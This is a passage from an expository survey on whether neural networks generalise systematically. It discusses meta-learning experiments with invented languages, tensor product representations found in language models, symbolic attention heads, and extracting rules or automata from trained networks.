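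Each problem, or episode, uses a tiny invented language. Four of its words stand for colours, and three are functions that do something to the colours next to them. The network receives study examples and a query, such as:

- **Study examples:** dax → red; wif → green; zup → yellow; dax fep → red red red; wif fep → green green green.
- **Query:** zup fep

"Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so the answer is "yellow yellow yellow". The study examples never combine "zup" with "fep", so "zup" has the same role as "jump" in SCAN.

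Training goes as follows:

1. A program invents a language by choosing at random which words are colours, which are functions and what each function does.
2. It writes 14 study examples and 10 queries in that language.
3. The network reads the study examples and a query as a single string and produces an answer.
4. The training procedure compares this with the correct answer and adjusts the weights.
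5. The program moves on to another language, and so on for 100,000 languages, which the network goes through 50 times.

"Dax" might mean red in one episode's language and blue in the next, where "zup" might be a function that swaps its neighbours. A network that stored "dax means red" in its weights would therefore usually be wrong. Finding "dax" among the study examples and using the colour beside it helps in every episode, so training favours weights that do this.

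Lake and Baroni freeze the network's weights during the test. The network can still handle a new language because its input includes the study examples, so the weights only have to contain a method for using them, just as a program doesn't need rewriting each time it is given a new list of facts.

This also avoids the problem of untrained weights that the height network had with Dan. This network has already combined "zup" with functions in thousands of other languages, and only the word's meaning is new.

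### How the network compared with people

Lake and Baroni recruited 25 adults online and tested them on one of these languages, which they had kept out of the network's training. The 14 study examples stayed on the screen while participants answered 10 queries.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the study examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
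| Share of errors that turned each word into a single colour | 24.4% | 56.3% |

An ordinary transformer trained only on the 14 study examples got every query wrong in all ten runs, so meta-learning made a large difference.

Lake and Baroni trained this network to give the correct answer in 80% of cases and a typical human mistake in the other 20%, proportions they chose to match people's accuracy. This makes the close match with people's scores less impressive. When the network always gave its most likely answer, its best training run scored 100%. People also did the task without first practising on 100,000 similar languages, as the network had.

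Other similarities to people are harder to dismiss. The network predicted fairly well which queries people would find difficult (a correlation of 0.79, though across only ten queries). *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that on a different task, meta-learned networks, like people, did better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

Meta-learning also largely solved the "jump" problem in SCAN, cutting the error rate from 99.27% to 0.22%. Lake and Baroni swapped the meanings of "jump", "run", "walk", "look", "left" and "right" between episodes, but not those of "twice" and "after". In some episodes, "jump twice" meant WALK WALK. From this, the network could learn that "jump" combines with other words in the same way as "walk", which the original training examples had not shown. However, Lake and Baroni had to choose which words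 to swap, so they supplied some of the structure themselves.

Even with this method, the network got every answer wrong on commands that needed longer action sequences than any in training. Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning works when a new problem resembles the practice problems, but won't by itself prepare a standard network for problems of a different kind.

### Retesting the published model

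Goodale and Mascarenhas examined a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers, so imitation of human mistakes can't explain its errors. They kept the original study examples, replaced the final query with 100 new ones, and tried each new query with every possible assignment of words to colours. The assignment makes no difference to someone who has learned the rules.

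| Result | Number of queries |
|---|---|
| Correct under every assignment | 51 |
| Correct under some assignments | 24 |
| Wrong under every assignment | 25 |

Goodale and Mascarenhas examined one query, which we can write as "red surround yellow after yellow thrice". "Surround" puts the first colour on both sides of the second, "thrice" repeats a colour three times, and "after" swaps the parts on either side of it. The correct answer is "yellow yellow yellow red yellow red". The model gave this answer under 1,993 of the 4,320 assignments, or 46%. Another 1,045 answers could come from grouping the words differently, but the remaining 1,282 didn't fit any grouping.

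Accuracy on this query depended heavily on the held-out colour, the one whose word occurred only by itself in the study examples:

| Held-out colour | Study examples in the original order | Study examples shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 16% | 41% |
| Pink | 38% | 67% |
| Purple | 50% | 69% |
| Red | 54% | 76% |
| Blue | 56% | 60% |
| Green | 62% | 73% |

Brenden Lake had suggested shuffling the examples, in case the model was having trouble with a particular order. Shuffling did help, but neither the order of the examples nor the colours should matter.

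Lake and Baroni's own test had included the same query with the held-out colour in all three places, and the model got it right. But the answer to "yellow surround yellow after yellow thrice" is six yellows however the words are grouped, so success on that query was weak evidence that the model had grouped them correctly.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the rule for "thrice" to other numbers of repetitions. All the function rules in training had produced between two and eight colours, and the model couldn't learn to repeat a colour once or nine times. The failure at nine is a familiar problem with length. Lake and Baroni had warned that the method might not handle rules outside the practice range. The failure at one is more surprising, because every colour word already has an answer of length one.

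Perhaps the most damaging result came from new networks that Goodale and Mascarenhas trained without any rules of length four. These networks couldn't reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although they had practised with three and five. People would probably have no trouble with this, as Goodale and Mascarenhas also expect, but they didn't test people on it or on the 100 new queries.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* questions how new the original test languages were. If one ignores the names of functions and colours, 179 of the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni set aside for validation have a combination of function rules that also occurred in training. The paper also reports that the model's accuracy on its three worst languages was only 41%, 52% and 54%. In the first, the model confused a word for "twice", which appeared in only one study example, with a word for "thrice". The retested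 model seems to be the one that learned to imitate human mistakes, which would explain why about a fifth of its answers were wrong, but not half.

### Would systematic behaviour be enough?

Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that even a perfect score would not have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, because Lake and Baroni neither show that their method guarantees systematic behaviour nor explain why it sometimes produces it. When Lake and Baroni trained the same transformer on the same study examples, but only to copy answers it could already see, it predicted people's responses far worse than the other meta-learned versions did. Lake and Baroni themselves attribute the systematic behaviour to the training data rather than to the network's design.

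A defender of meta-learning could reply that adults have no gaps in what they understand because every child gets a lot of practice at recombining words, and this practice reliably removes any gaps. This seems to be a legitimate kind of explanation, although it differs from the one Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. But both claims about children would need evidence. Lake and Baroni accept that children don't learn from a stream of invented grammars, and point out only that children get better at learning and combining words as they grow older. The retest also suggests that even a great deal of practice can leave gaps.

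Lake and Baroni do not appear to have published a reply. A different kind of meta-learning offers some support for their general approach, because it can lead a network to gain related abilities together. Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, trained the starting weights of a transformer so that it could learn a new task in very few steps. Each task was to produce sequences that alternate between two numbers, such as "5 42 5 42". On a scale where 1 is perfect, the meta-learned networks scored 1.00 after one update to their weights, whereas ordinary transformers scored 0.06 after five.

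Tenenbaum and McCoy then took the weights of a network that had learned to alternate 1 and 5, added the weights of one that had learned to alternate 2 and 6, and subtracted the weights of one that had learned to alternate 2 and 5. The resulting network alternated 1 and 6 without any direct training on that pair.

This is similar to the language with four sentences. If learning any three of the abilities determines what the fourth must look like, that begins to explain why they go together. But the researchers, not the network, did the addition, and they had trained the starting weights on pairs from the same set of numbers. Alternating two numbers is also much simpler than understanding sentences.

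### Judging people and networks by the same standard

Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, argue that modern networks do about as well as people when researchers judge both by the same behaviour. If so, that behaviour is no longer evidence that people reason with symbols.

Much of their evidence comes from large language models. For example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 produced had a grammatical structure that did not appear in its training data. Later models can write, in the style of Shakespeare, a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, a combination unlikely to have appeared in their training data.

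People are not perfectly systematic. They lose track of grammatical sentences such as "the rat the cat the dog chased bit died". Both people and language models judge the logic of an argument less accurately when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world. A model that always follows the rules would therefore be a poor model of people. In Lake and Baroni's experiment, the network that had learned typical human mistakes predicted people's answers much better than the one trained only on correct answers.

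Griffiths and colleagues don't claim that the gap has closed. Capital letters, misspellings or a change of tone can still alter a language model's behaviour in unexpected ways. Language models also train on trillions of words, whereas people learn their first language from an estimated 10 to 100 million.

This is a good reply to anyone who holds networks to a standard that people don't meet. But two systems can get the same score for different reasons. Someone who loses concentration may get any query wrong, but would probably get it right on another attempt. The network that Goodale and Mascarenhas retested got 25 queries wrong under all 4,320 assignments, which looks more like a rule it hadn't learned than a lapse. To find out whether people also get particular queries wrong consistently, researchers would have to give them the same 100 queries.

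In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) gave people and networks nearly the same test. They taught each group an invented verb through active sentences of the form "The ... has always blorked the ...". In one experiment, only white things could blork and only red things could be blorked, a restriction that no existing English verb has. The test included passive sentences of the form "The ... has always been blorked by the ...", where the red thing has to come first.

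People did about as well on the passive sentences as on the active ones, but all six language models did clearly worse on the passive ones. The models succeeded on these only when the verb could have a familiar meaning, for example, when people blorked drinks. They seem to have relied on resemblance to known verbs, whereas people used only the form of the sentence. The 1986 past-tense network similarly relied on resemblance in sound.

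These models were small, however, with at most 2.8 billion weights, and they learned the verb through changes to those weights. Lake and Baroni's results show that a network can generalise very differently when the examples are part of its input. A current large model given the same sentences in a prompt might well do better.

### Tests of larger language models

Lake and Baroni also tested GPT-4 on their invented languages, and it got 58% right, according to Goodale and Mascarenhas, who take this as evidence that broad training on text is not enough to make a network systematic. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and there seems to be no published result on this task for the leading models of 2026, so the figure is weak evidence of what language models can do now.

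*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a comparable test that replaces the words with shapes on a 10 × 10 grid. In one puzzle, L-shaped objects move down one cell, green objects flip over, and objects near a certain grey shape grow by a row. The study examples show each change alone and in pairs, and the query requires all three at once.

A transformer with only 5.7 million weights, trained by Lake and Baroni's method, did much better than GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini. It also handled combinations of changes that hadn't occurred together in its training. But the comparison was uneven, because the small network had been trained on more than 80,000 such puzzles and the large models had not. Mondorf and colleagues also ran o3-mini, the only one of the three designed to reason at length, on its low setting. A language model with 8 billion weights that was trained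 further on each test's examples did about as well as the small network. So the large models' failure may have come more from a lack of training on these puzzles than from a limit on what such models can learn.

Tests on real languages raise another difficulty, because a language model may already know the answers. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) asks models to work out grammatical features of 195 languages from examples. Some models recognised the language and recalled its grammar, or assumed that it worked like the language of the translations. Once the researchers removed both shortcuts, the models did no better than they would have by always giving the most common answer. The task is harder than Lake and Baroni's, because a real grammar is much less tidy than three invented functions. The result still shows why invented words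 are useful, since a model can't have memorised what "zup fep" means if the meaning changes with every test.

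## Do trained networks build symbolic structure inside their vectors?

Researchers can't tell from a network's answers whether it represents a sentence as parts in positions or relies on resemblance to familiar examples. They can look for the parts and positions directly in the network's vectors, the lists of numbers it computes from its input. In the late 1980s, Smolensky developed a precise idea of what to look for, the tensor product representation, which is a way of writing a symbolic structure as a vector.

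### Binding by multiplication

Suppose John is the vector (1, 0) and Mary is (0, 1). The simplest way to represent "John loves Mary" is to add the vectors of its words. The verb's vector is the same whoever loves whom, so we can leave it out. The sum is (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), but "Mary loves John" also gives (1, 1).

Smolensky's method adds a vector for each role. Let the agent, the one who loves, be (1, 0) and the patient, the one who is loved, be (0, 1). To bind a name to a role, we multiply each number in the name's vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives four products:

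| | Name 1 × role 1 | Name 1 × role 2 | Name 2 × role 1 | Name 2 × role 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mary as patient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **John loves Mary (sum)** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mary as agent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| John as patient | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mary loves John (sum)** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two sentences now have different vectors. To find the agent of "John loves Mary", we write its four numbers as two rows, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and multiply each row by the agent vector. The first row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the second gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. The result is (1, 0), the vector for John. Multiplying the same rows by the patient vector gives (0, 1), the vector for Mary.

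With such simple vectors, each of the four numbers stands for one name in one role, much like the input units of the height network. With other vectors, the bindings can overlap. If the patient vector is (0.6, 0.8), the rows for "John loves Mary" are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying by the agent vector gives (1, 0.6), a mixture of John and Mary. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead gives exactly (1, 0), because Mary's part becomes 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. Each name can be recovered exactly as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Role vectors of two numbers can therefore keep only two roles fully separate.

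The same multiplication binds any name to any role, so a network that uses it for "John loves Mary" can also represent "Mary loves John". But the vector grows with each level of nesting. In "John knows that Mary loves John", what John knows already takes four numbers. Binding it to a role gives eight, and each further level doubles the total. With 100 numbers per name and 10 per role, a name three levels deep takes 100 × 10³ = 100,000 numbers. Smolensky (2012), in *Cognition*, accepts that handling strings of unlimited length this way would take infinitely many units, although a finite description could still specify the weights. In practice, one can compress the products into a shorter vector and accept some errors.

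### Do the constituents do any work?

Fodor and McLaughlin objected in 1990 that a tensor product, unlike a written sentence, doesn't contain its parts. Only their sum is present in the network. If a unit's activity is 5, nothing about the unit shows whether the 5 came from 2 + 3 or 1 + 4. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that parts which aren't there can't cause anything, so no process in the network can respond to the fact that John is the agent. Aydede (1997) examines their argument in *Language of Thought*.

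Smolensky agrees that the network's mechanisms work below the level of concepts, but points out that the function they compute can still have an exact symbolic description. In our four-number code, for example, a network can turn "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John" by swapping the first number with the second and the third with the fourth, so that (1, 0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). The four links that make this swap reverse the roles of any two names, whatever vectors represent them. None of the links is specific to John, and the network never extracts his vector, yet its output depends on which role he had.

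The earlier example of doubling a number code shows the same thing, but neither example shows that networks can do all their reasoning this way. Aydede noted that Fodor and McLaughlin had treated the impossibility as obvious instead of arguing for it, and he thought in 1997 that nobody yet knew whether they were right.

He also argued that a network of this kind would still have a language of thought, because the arguments for such a language require structured representations and processes that respond to the structure, but not parts written side by side. If he is right, tensor products are less of an alternative to symbolic models than Smolensky thought, even if they work.

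### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

Smolensky proposed tensor products as a way to design networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether ordinary training produces them. Smolensky is one of the four authors, so the paper is partly a test of his own idea. Their method, DISCOVER, has four steps:

1. Take a trained network in which an encoder turns the input into a vector and a decoder turns the vector into the output.
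2. Choose a role scheme, which divides each input into fillers (its elements) and roles (their positions).
3. Fit the formula E ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b to the encoder's vectors. Here f and r are filler and role vectors, ⊗ is the multiplication described above, W is a table of weights that resizes, stretches and rotates the sum, and b is a constant vector. A training procedure finds all these numbers by reducing the squared difference between the formula and the real vectors.
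4. Give the decoder the formula's vector instead of the encoder's, and count how often the entire output is correct.

The formula is restrictive, and a network's vectors need not satisfy it. If roles count positions from the left, for example, then the vector for QMZ minus the vector for QS plus the vector for VS must equal the vector for VMZ.

McCoy and colleagues began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. Interleaving takes letters alternately from the two ends, so QMZVR becomes QRMVZ. They trained ten networks for each combination of task and architecture, using feed-forward networks, GRUs, transformers and transformers whose decoder could see only one vector. They then fitted formulas with five role schemes:

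| Role scheme | Role of M in QMZC | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| From the left | Second | 6 |
| From the right | Third from last | 6 |
| Both directions | Second, and third from last | 21 |
| Neighbours | Between Q and Z | 729 |
| No order | The same as every other letter | 1 |

With roles based on positions counted from both directions, the decoders averaged at least 97% accuracy for every task and architecture, and over 99% for all but one. The neighbour scheme, similar to the encoding in the 1986 past-tense network, always did worse despite having far more roles, so a good fit depends on more than having many adjustable numbers.

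The best scheme also depended on the task. For GRUs that reversed lists, counting from the right worked almost as well as counting from both directions, while counting from the left worked poorly. That makes sense, because the last letter of the input has to come out first.

### Full stops in seven language models

McCoy and colleagues then studied seven open language models, including Llama-3.1-8b, Gemma-3-27b and GPT-OSS-20b. A language model computes a vector for every token at every layer. They chose the vector for the full stop at the end of a list or sentence, the first place where the model could have stored all of it.

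To check that the vector contained the words, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the text from it alone. The decoder recovered simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly, and usually got over 85% of lists and over 50% of more complex sentences exactly right. The formula's vectors worked as well as the real ones for simple sentences and about as well for lists.

For complex sentences, the formula's vectors worked better than the model's own. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder reconstructed 71% of sentences from the model's vectors and 96% from the formula's, although it had been trained only on the model's. The best roles were again positions counted from both ends of the sentence. Roles based on grammar did worse, even when McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to produce the sentence's grammatical structure. These vectors seem to store mainly word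 order.

### Six tasks with GPT-OSS

A new decoder may recover structure that the language model does not use. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a more demanding test on GPT-OSS-20b, with the model as the decoder. They replaced its vectors for the input with vectors computed from the formula, at every layer and for every token whose vector varied between problems, and had the model generate its answer from them.

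| Task | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
| Running code | Python code that puts Q in front of the list S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| Active to passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Past to present tense | The detective recognized the astronauts. | The detective recognizes the astronauts. |
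| Statement to question | The professor would visit the musician. | Would the professor visit the musician? |

With its own vectors, GPT-OSS answered 76% of the syllogisms correctly and scored at least 94% on every other task. With the best formula, its accuracy on each task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its original score.

The best formula used roles specific to each task, such as "subject noun" or "second item of list y". It also assumed that each token's vector stores the earlier tokens as well as the current one. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "poet" would contain all five words, and the role of "spy" would combine its own position with that of "poet". Formulas that assumed each vector stores only the current token did worse. For the language tasks, roles based on position counted from both ends did nearly as well as grammatical roles.

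### Changing one constituent

If a vector is a sum of bindings, researchers can replace one binding without changing the others. To change QMZ into QMU, for example, they subtract the formula's vector for "Z in third place" and add the one for "U in third place". This usually changes every number in the vector by a small amount. If the network then produces the output it would give for QMU, the binding affects its behaviour.

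McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit in GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, and the model gave the intended new answer 90.3% of the time on average. When they changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, its answer usually changed from −14 to −34, as it should. They could also change a role instead of a filler, making the model respond to "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were polite.

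An edit of this sort might only move a word from one place in the line to another. McCoy and colleagues checked this with pairs of sentences such as:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognized the librarian.
- The dancer recognized the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, moving "popular" to "librarian" shifts it from fifth to eighth place, but the grammatical change differs. If only word order mattered, an edit made for one sentence should also work on the other. With prepositional phrases such as "behind the tutor", edits made for the other sentence worked at most 7% of the time, while edits made for the sentence itself worked at least 94% of the time. With clauses such as "who the professor stops", edits made for the other sentence worked up to 61% of the time, so those edits depended partly on word order.

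These results answer Fodor and McLaughlin fairly well. GPT-OSS usually responds to a change in one binding even though no unit or group of units contains that binding alone. Fodor and McLaughlin could insist that the cause is the change in the numbers, but one could say the same about the voltages that store a symbol in an ordinary computer.

### Are the networks approximately symbolic?

McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks are close to being symbol systems but not quite, a view they call limitivism and trace to Smolensky's 1988 paper. They reject the eliminativist view that theories of thought can do without symbols, because the networks developed symbolic structure without being given symbols. They also reject the implementationalist view that these networks simply run a symbol system, because nearly 10% of the edits failed and the decoder did better with the formula's vectors than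 with the real ones.

The argument against eliminativism is strong for these tasks, but McCoy and colleagues point out that a simple program could do all of them perfectly. They also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter, and found that a formula ignoring order fitted the networks' vectors reasonably well. Networks may therefore build this kind of structure mainly when a task needs it. It is still unknown how much of it they use for ordinary language, which is full of exceptions and matters of degree.

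The argument against implementationalism seems weaker, because an edit can fail when the formula is slightly wrong, even if the network is perfectly symbolic. The researchers supplied the role schemes by hand, and a poor choice can mislead. Someone who looked only at the left-to-right formula for the list-reversing GRUs would have concluded that those networks were barely symbolic.

The difference between 71% and 96% is also hard to interpret. The formula builds its vector from the sentence itself, so it restores any word that the model's own vector has partly lost. If lost words explain the difference, that supports McCoy and colleagues, since a proper symbol system would have kept them. But the full stop's vector must also contain information that helps the model predict what comes next. If that information interfered with the decoder, the symbolic structure could be exact and simply share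 the vector with it.

A good fit also doesn't show that the network uses the same roles as the formula. It means the formula captures everything the decoder needs, but it may also contain distinctions that the network doesn't make. For example, roles that count from both ends would fit a network that counts only from the left, because the formula doesn't have to use the count from the right. McCoy and colleagues accept this, and claim only that some tensor product formula fits, not that they have found the network's own roles.

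A more serious possibility is that the network has no general way of binding and has just learned a separate vector for each pair, such as "A in first place". To see whether DISCOVER could detect this, McCoy and colleagues built such a network, with a random vector for every pair. The formula fitted it well but couldn't predict the vectors for pairs left out of the formula's training. It could predict them for a network built with true tensor products.

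They then repeated this test on the trained networks. For a list with n unfamiliar pairs, placing the familiar letters and guessing the order of the rest is right once in n! attempts (once in 6 for three pairs). The formulas did clearly better than this for nearly all the letter networks, for the full stops in all seven language models and for five of the six GPT-OSS tasks. This is probably the best evidence that the networks have a general way of binding.

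The result depended on an added penalty that pushed the formula to use fewer dimensions. The table shows how much it mattered on the examples that McCoy and colleagues used to set its strength:

| Vectors | Unfamiliar pairs | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stops in three language models | 5 | 0% | 86–90% |
| GPT-OSS, arithmetic | 2 | 8% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS, syllogisms | 2 | 79% | 94% |
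| GPT-OSS, running code | 2 | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS, the three language tasks | 2 | 100% | 100% |

The formula still failed on the network with random vectors, so the penalty didn't create the structure. But without the penalty, a formula can fit every familiar pair and fail on new ones, just as a network can. For arithmetic, even the higher figure is below the 50% that guessing would give with two pairs. Yet edits to arithmetic problems worked very well, so success at editing familiar pairs doesn't guarantee a general way of binding.

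Finally, the method describes the vectors but not how the network computes or uses them. McCoy and colleagues compare themselves to a biologist who studies a feather's structure but not how it grows. In the arithmetic task, the formula adds a separate contribution for each token, so it can't multiply two of the numbers, and it doesn't show how GPT-OSS does the multiplication. For the network to be strongly equivalent to a symbolic program, these steps would have to match too.

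### Attention heads that work with variables

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied the steps themselves in a larger model, Llama3-70B. Their task resembles the one Marcus and colleagues gave to infants. They gave the model two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern and had it complete a third, such as "cup tree cup, lamp fish lamp, road milk …". The tokens were random, so the model couldn't rely on which words usually go together. The model was right 95% of the time.

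Yang and colleagues traced the answer through three groups of attention heads, the parts of a layer that each gather information from other tokens in their own way:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the words within each example. The last "cup" matches the first, so they mark it as an A, whatever the word is.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" look at the last item of each earlier example and predict that the next item is also an A.
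3. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that is A in the current example, which is "road".

The last step is what a program does when it looks up the value of a variable.

To test the first step, Yang and colleagues used pairs of examples like "cup tree cup" and "tree cup cup". Both end in "cup", but it is an A in one and a B in the other. When they copied the activity of certain heads at that word from one prompt to the other, the model's preference shifted towards the answer for the source prompt's pattern. The word was the same in both, so the heads must have passed on something about its role. These heads also produced similar outputs for different words in the same role.

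This is good evidence for simple variables. Yang and colleagues suggest that the early heads pass on a word's position within its example. With only two patterns of three words, an "A" may be nothing more than that position. It remains to be shown that the model uses the same heads for rules with more variables, such as the one about height.

Another network can solve the task differently. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers on a similar task with a single example in each prompt. These networks also developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two groups. They kept the two words of the incomplete example in separate parts of a vector, then either rotated the vector or left it unchanged, depending on the pattern, to put the right word where the output could use it. Two networks can therefore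 both use variables and give the same answers without being strongly equivalent.

### Structured vectors and new combinations

Networks often fail on new combinations of fillers and roles, which may seem odd if they bind the two systematically. McCoy and colleagues mention networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" was only ever the subject, which often made mistakes when it was the object. The researchers' own tests on unfamiliar pairs don't contradict this, because they withheld those pairs when training the formula but not when training the network.

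McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may learn structured vectors only for combinations that appeared in its training data. Their example is word2vec, a program that learns one vector per word and stores them in a table. In its vectors, king − man + woman is roughly equal to queen, but the program has no rule that enforces this. Training adjusts each vector separately until they fit together, so if "queen" never appeared in the training text, its vector would be arbitrary. They haven't shown that this happens in larger networks.

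A network may also do without general variables if its training examples allow an easier solution. Li and Webb measured this by swapping the average vector for A with the one for B inside the network. If the network uses these vectors as variables, it should switch to the answer for the other pattern. The table shows how often it did:

| What varied in training | Less variety | More variety |
|---|---|---|
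| Number of examples | 200: about 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Share of words that only ever appear in one role | All: about 0% | None: 98% |
| Number of words (with two patterns) | 50: 0% | 500: nearly 100% |
| Number of patterns (with 100 words) | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

The second row is the most relevant to new combinations. When each word had only one role, the networks scored nearly 100% on new examples of the familiar kind, because they could learn which words were A's and which were B's. Li and Webb then reversed the roles. Networks trained on 100 words and two patterns failed, much as Lake and Baroni's networks had failed with "jump twice". Networks trained on larger vocabularies handled the reversal, probably because memorising every word's role was harder than learning the pattern.

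Networks with small vocabularies also developed variables when trained for much longer. Even simple feed-forward networks without attention developed similar variables when the training data were varied enough. On this task, networks could learn variables from varied examples and did not need the built-in ones that Marcus thought necessary, although the reversal test included no entirely new words.

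## Can rules be extracted from a trained network, and do they hold on new inputs?

Since about 1990, researchers have used rule extraction to turn a trained network into a symbolic model, such as an automaton or a decision tree, that should behave as the network does. In the studies of tensor products, by contrast, researchers first proposed a structure and then checked whether a network's vectors fitted it. Extracted models often agree with their networks on nearly every input tried, but they may not agree on other inputs.

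### Turning internal states into an automaton

A recurrent network's activities change with each symbol it reads, much as a finite automaton moves from state to state. Most early work assumed, as *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) recalls, that if a network has learned a rule an automaton can follow, its activities should form clusters, one for each state of the automaton.

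Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and their colleagues developed this idea in the 1990s. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, describe the method that Omlin and Giles published in 1996:

1. Divide the range of each unit's activity into q equal intervals. This divides all possible patterns of activity into cells.
2. Start the network and note which cell it is in. That cell becomes the automaton's starting state.
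3. Feed in each possible symbol and note which cell the network moves to. Each new cell becomes another state.
4. Repeat this from every new state until no new cells appear.

The result can depend on q, the number of intervals into which each unit's range of activity is divided. Suppose a network accepts a row of a's if its length is a multiple of 3, and keeps count with a single unit whose activity goes from 0.1 to 0.4 to 0.9 and back to 0.1. With q = 3, the three values fall into different cells, and the method finds the correct three-state automaton. With q = 2, both 0.1 and 0.4 fall into the lower cell. Reading an a from the starting state then leads back to the same cell, so the method stops and returns a one-state automaton that accepts every row of a's.

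A larger q avoids this mistake, but the number of cells is q raised to the number of units. Omlin and Giles used networks with 8 units, which have 256 cells when q = 2. With the same q, a network with 50 units has more than 10¹⁵ cells. Other researchers used clustering programs to group the states, but still had to choose settings such as the number of clusters in advance.

### Fidelity and accuracy

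Craven and Shavlik's program TREPAN, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), builds a decision tree from a trained network's classifications of examples, without using the network's internal states. Ordinary tree-building programs such as C4.5 divide up a fixed set of training examples, so they have few left when they choose the questions near the bottom of the tree. TREPAN can generate more examples and label them with the network, and it uses at least 1,000 examples to choose each question.

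TREPAN first extends the branch where the tree could gain the most agreement with the network. It scores each branch by multiplying the share of examples that reach it by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that 40% of examples reach, with 10% disagreement, scores 0.04. A branch that only 10% reach, with 50% disagreement, scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends it first.

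Craven and Shavlik measured the tree's fidelity, the percentage of test examples on which it gives the same answer as the network, and its accuracy, the percentage on which it gives the correct answer. A fidelity of 100% would make the tree and the network weakly equivalent on the test set.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Network errors that TREPAN repeats |
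|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |

The last column isn't in the paper but follows from the others if each task has two possible answers, because one model must then be right whenever the two disagree. For protein-coding DNA, they disagreed on 7.6% of examples and the network was 2.7 percentage points more accurate, so only the network was right on about 5.15% of examples and only the tree on about 2.45%. Since the network was wrong on 5.9%, the tree repeated only 58% of its errors. A tree can therefore have high fidelity and still fail to reproduce many of the network's mistakes.

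Whether extracted rules need to match the network depends on their purpose. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* points out that if researchers use a network only to help them find good rules, accuracy matters most. Extracted rules have sometimes generalised better than the network they came from, but users can't learn about a network's errors from rules that correct them.

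### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold* (1993), John Kolen argued that an extracted automaton may reflect the extraction method more than the network. Two situations are the same state of an automaton only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Nearby patterns of network activity may not meet this condition.

One of his examples is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. Suppose an observer records only whether the number is in the lower third (A), the middle third (B) or the upper third (C). The rule takes 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.4, so A can be followed by either A or B. The rule is deterministic, but to the observer it looks like a machine that sometimes chooses at random. Narrower intervals don't remove this apparent randomness, because each step doubles the distance between nearby numbers, so the numbers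 from one interval always spread over at least two.

Kolen showed that a recurrent network with three units can behave similarly. He started it from 1,000 points, all within 0.01 of a central point. By the seventh update, some gave a different output from the rest, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the full range of states the network visits.

He also argued that the observer's choice of regions can change what type of machine seems to be at work. For example, an observer might note at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the right or the left. The record is a run of r's, then a run of l's of almost the same length, and so on. A machine that describes the records of wheels of every speed must be able to compare the lengths of two runs, which takes a stack or a counter. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, the machine must compare three runs, and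 a single stack is not enough.

This example is less troubling for someone studying a single network, because it depends on a collection of wheels. A wheel with a fixed speed produces at most three different pairs of runs when there are two regions, and at most seven different triples when there are three, so a finite automaton can list them.

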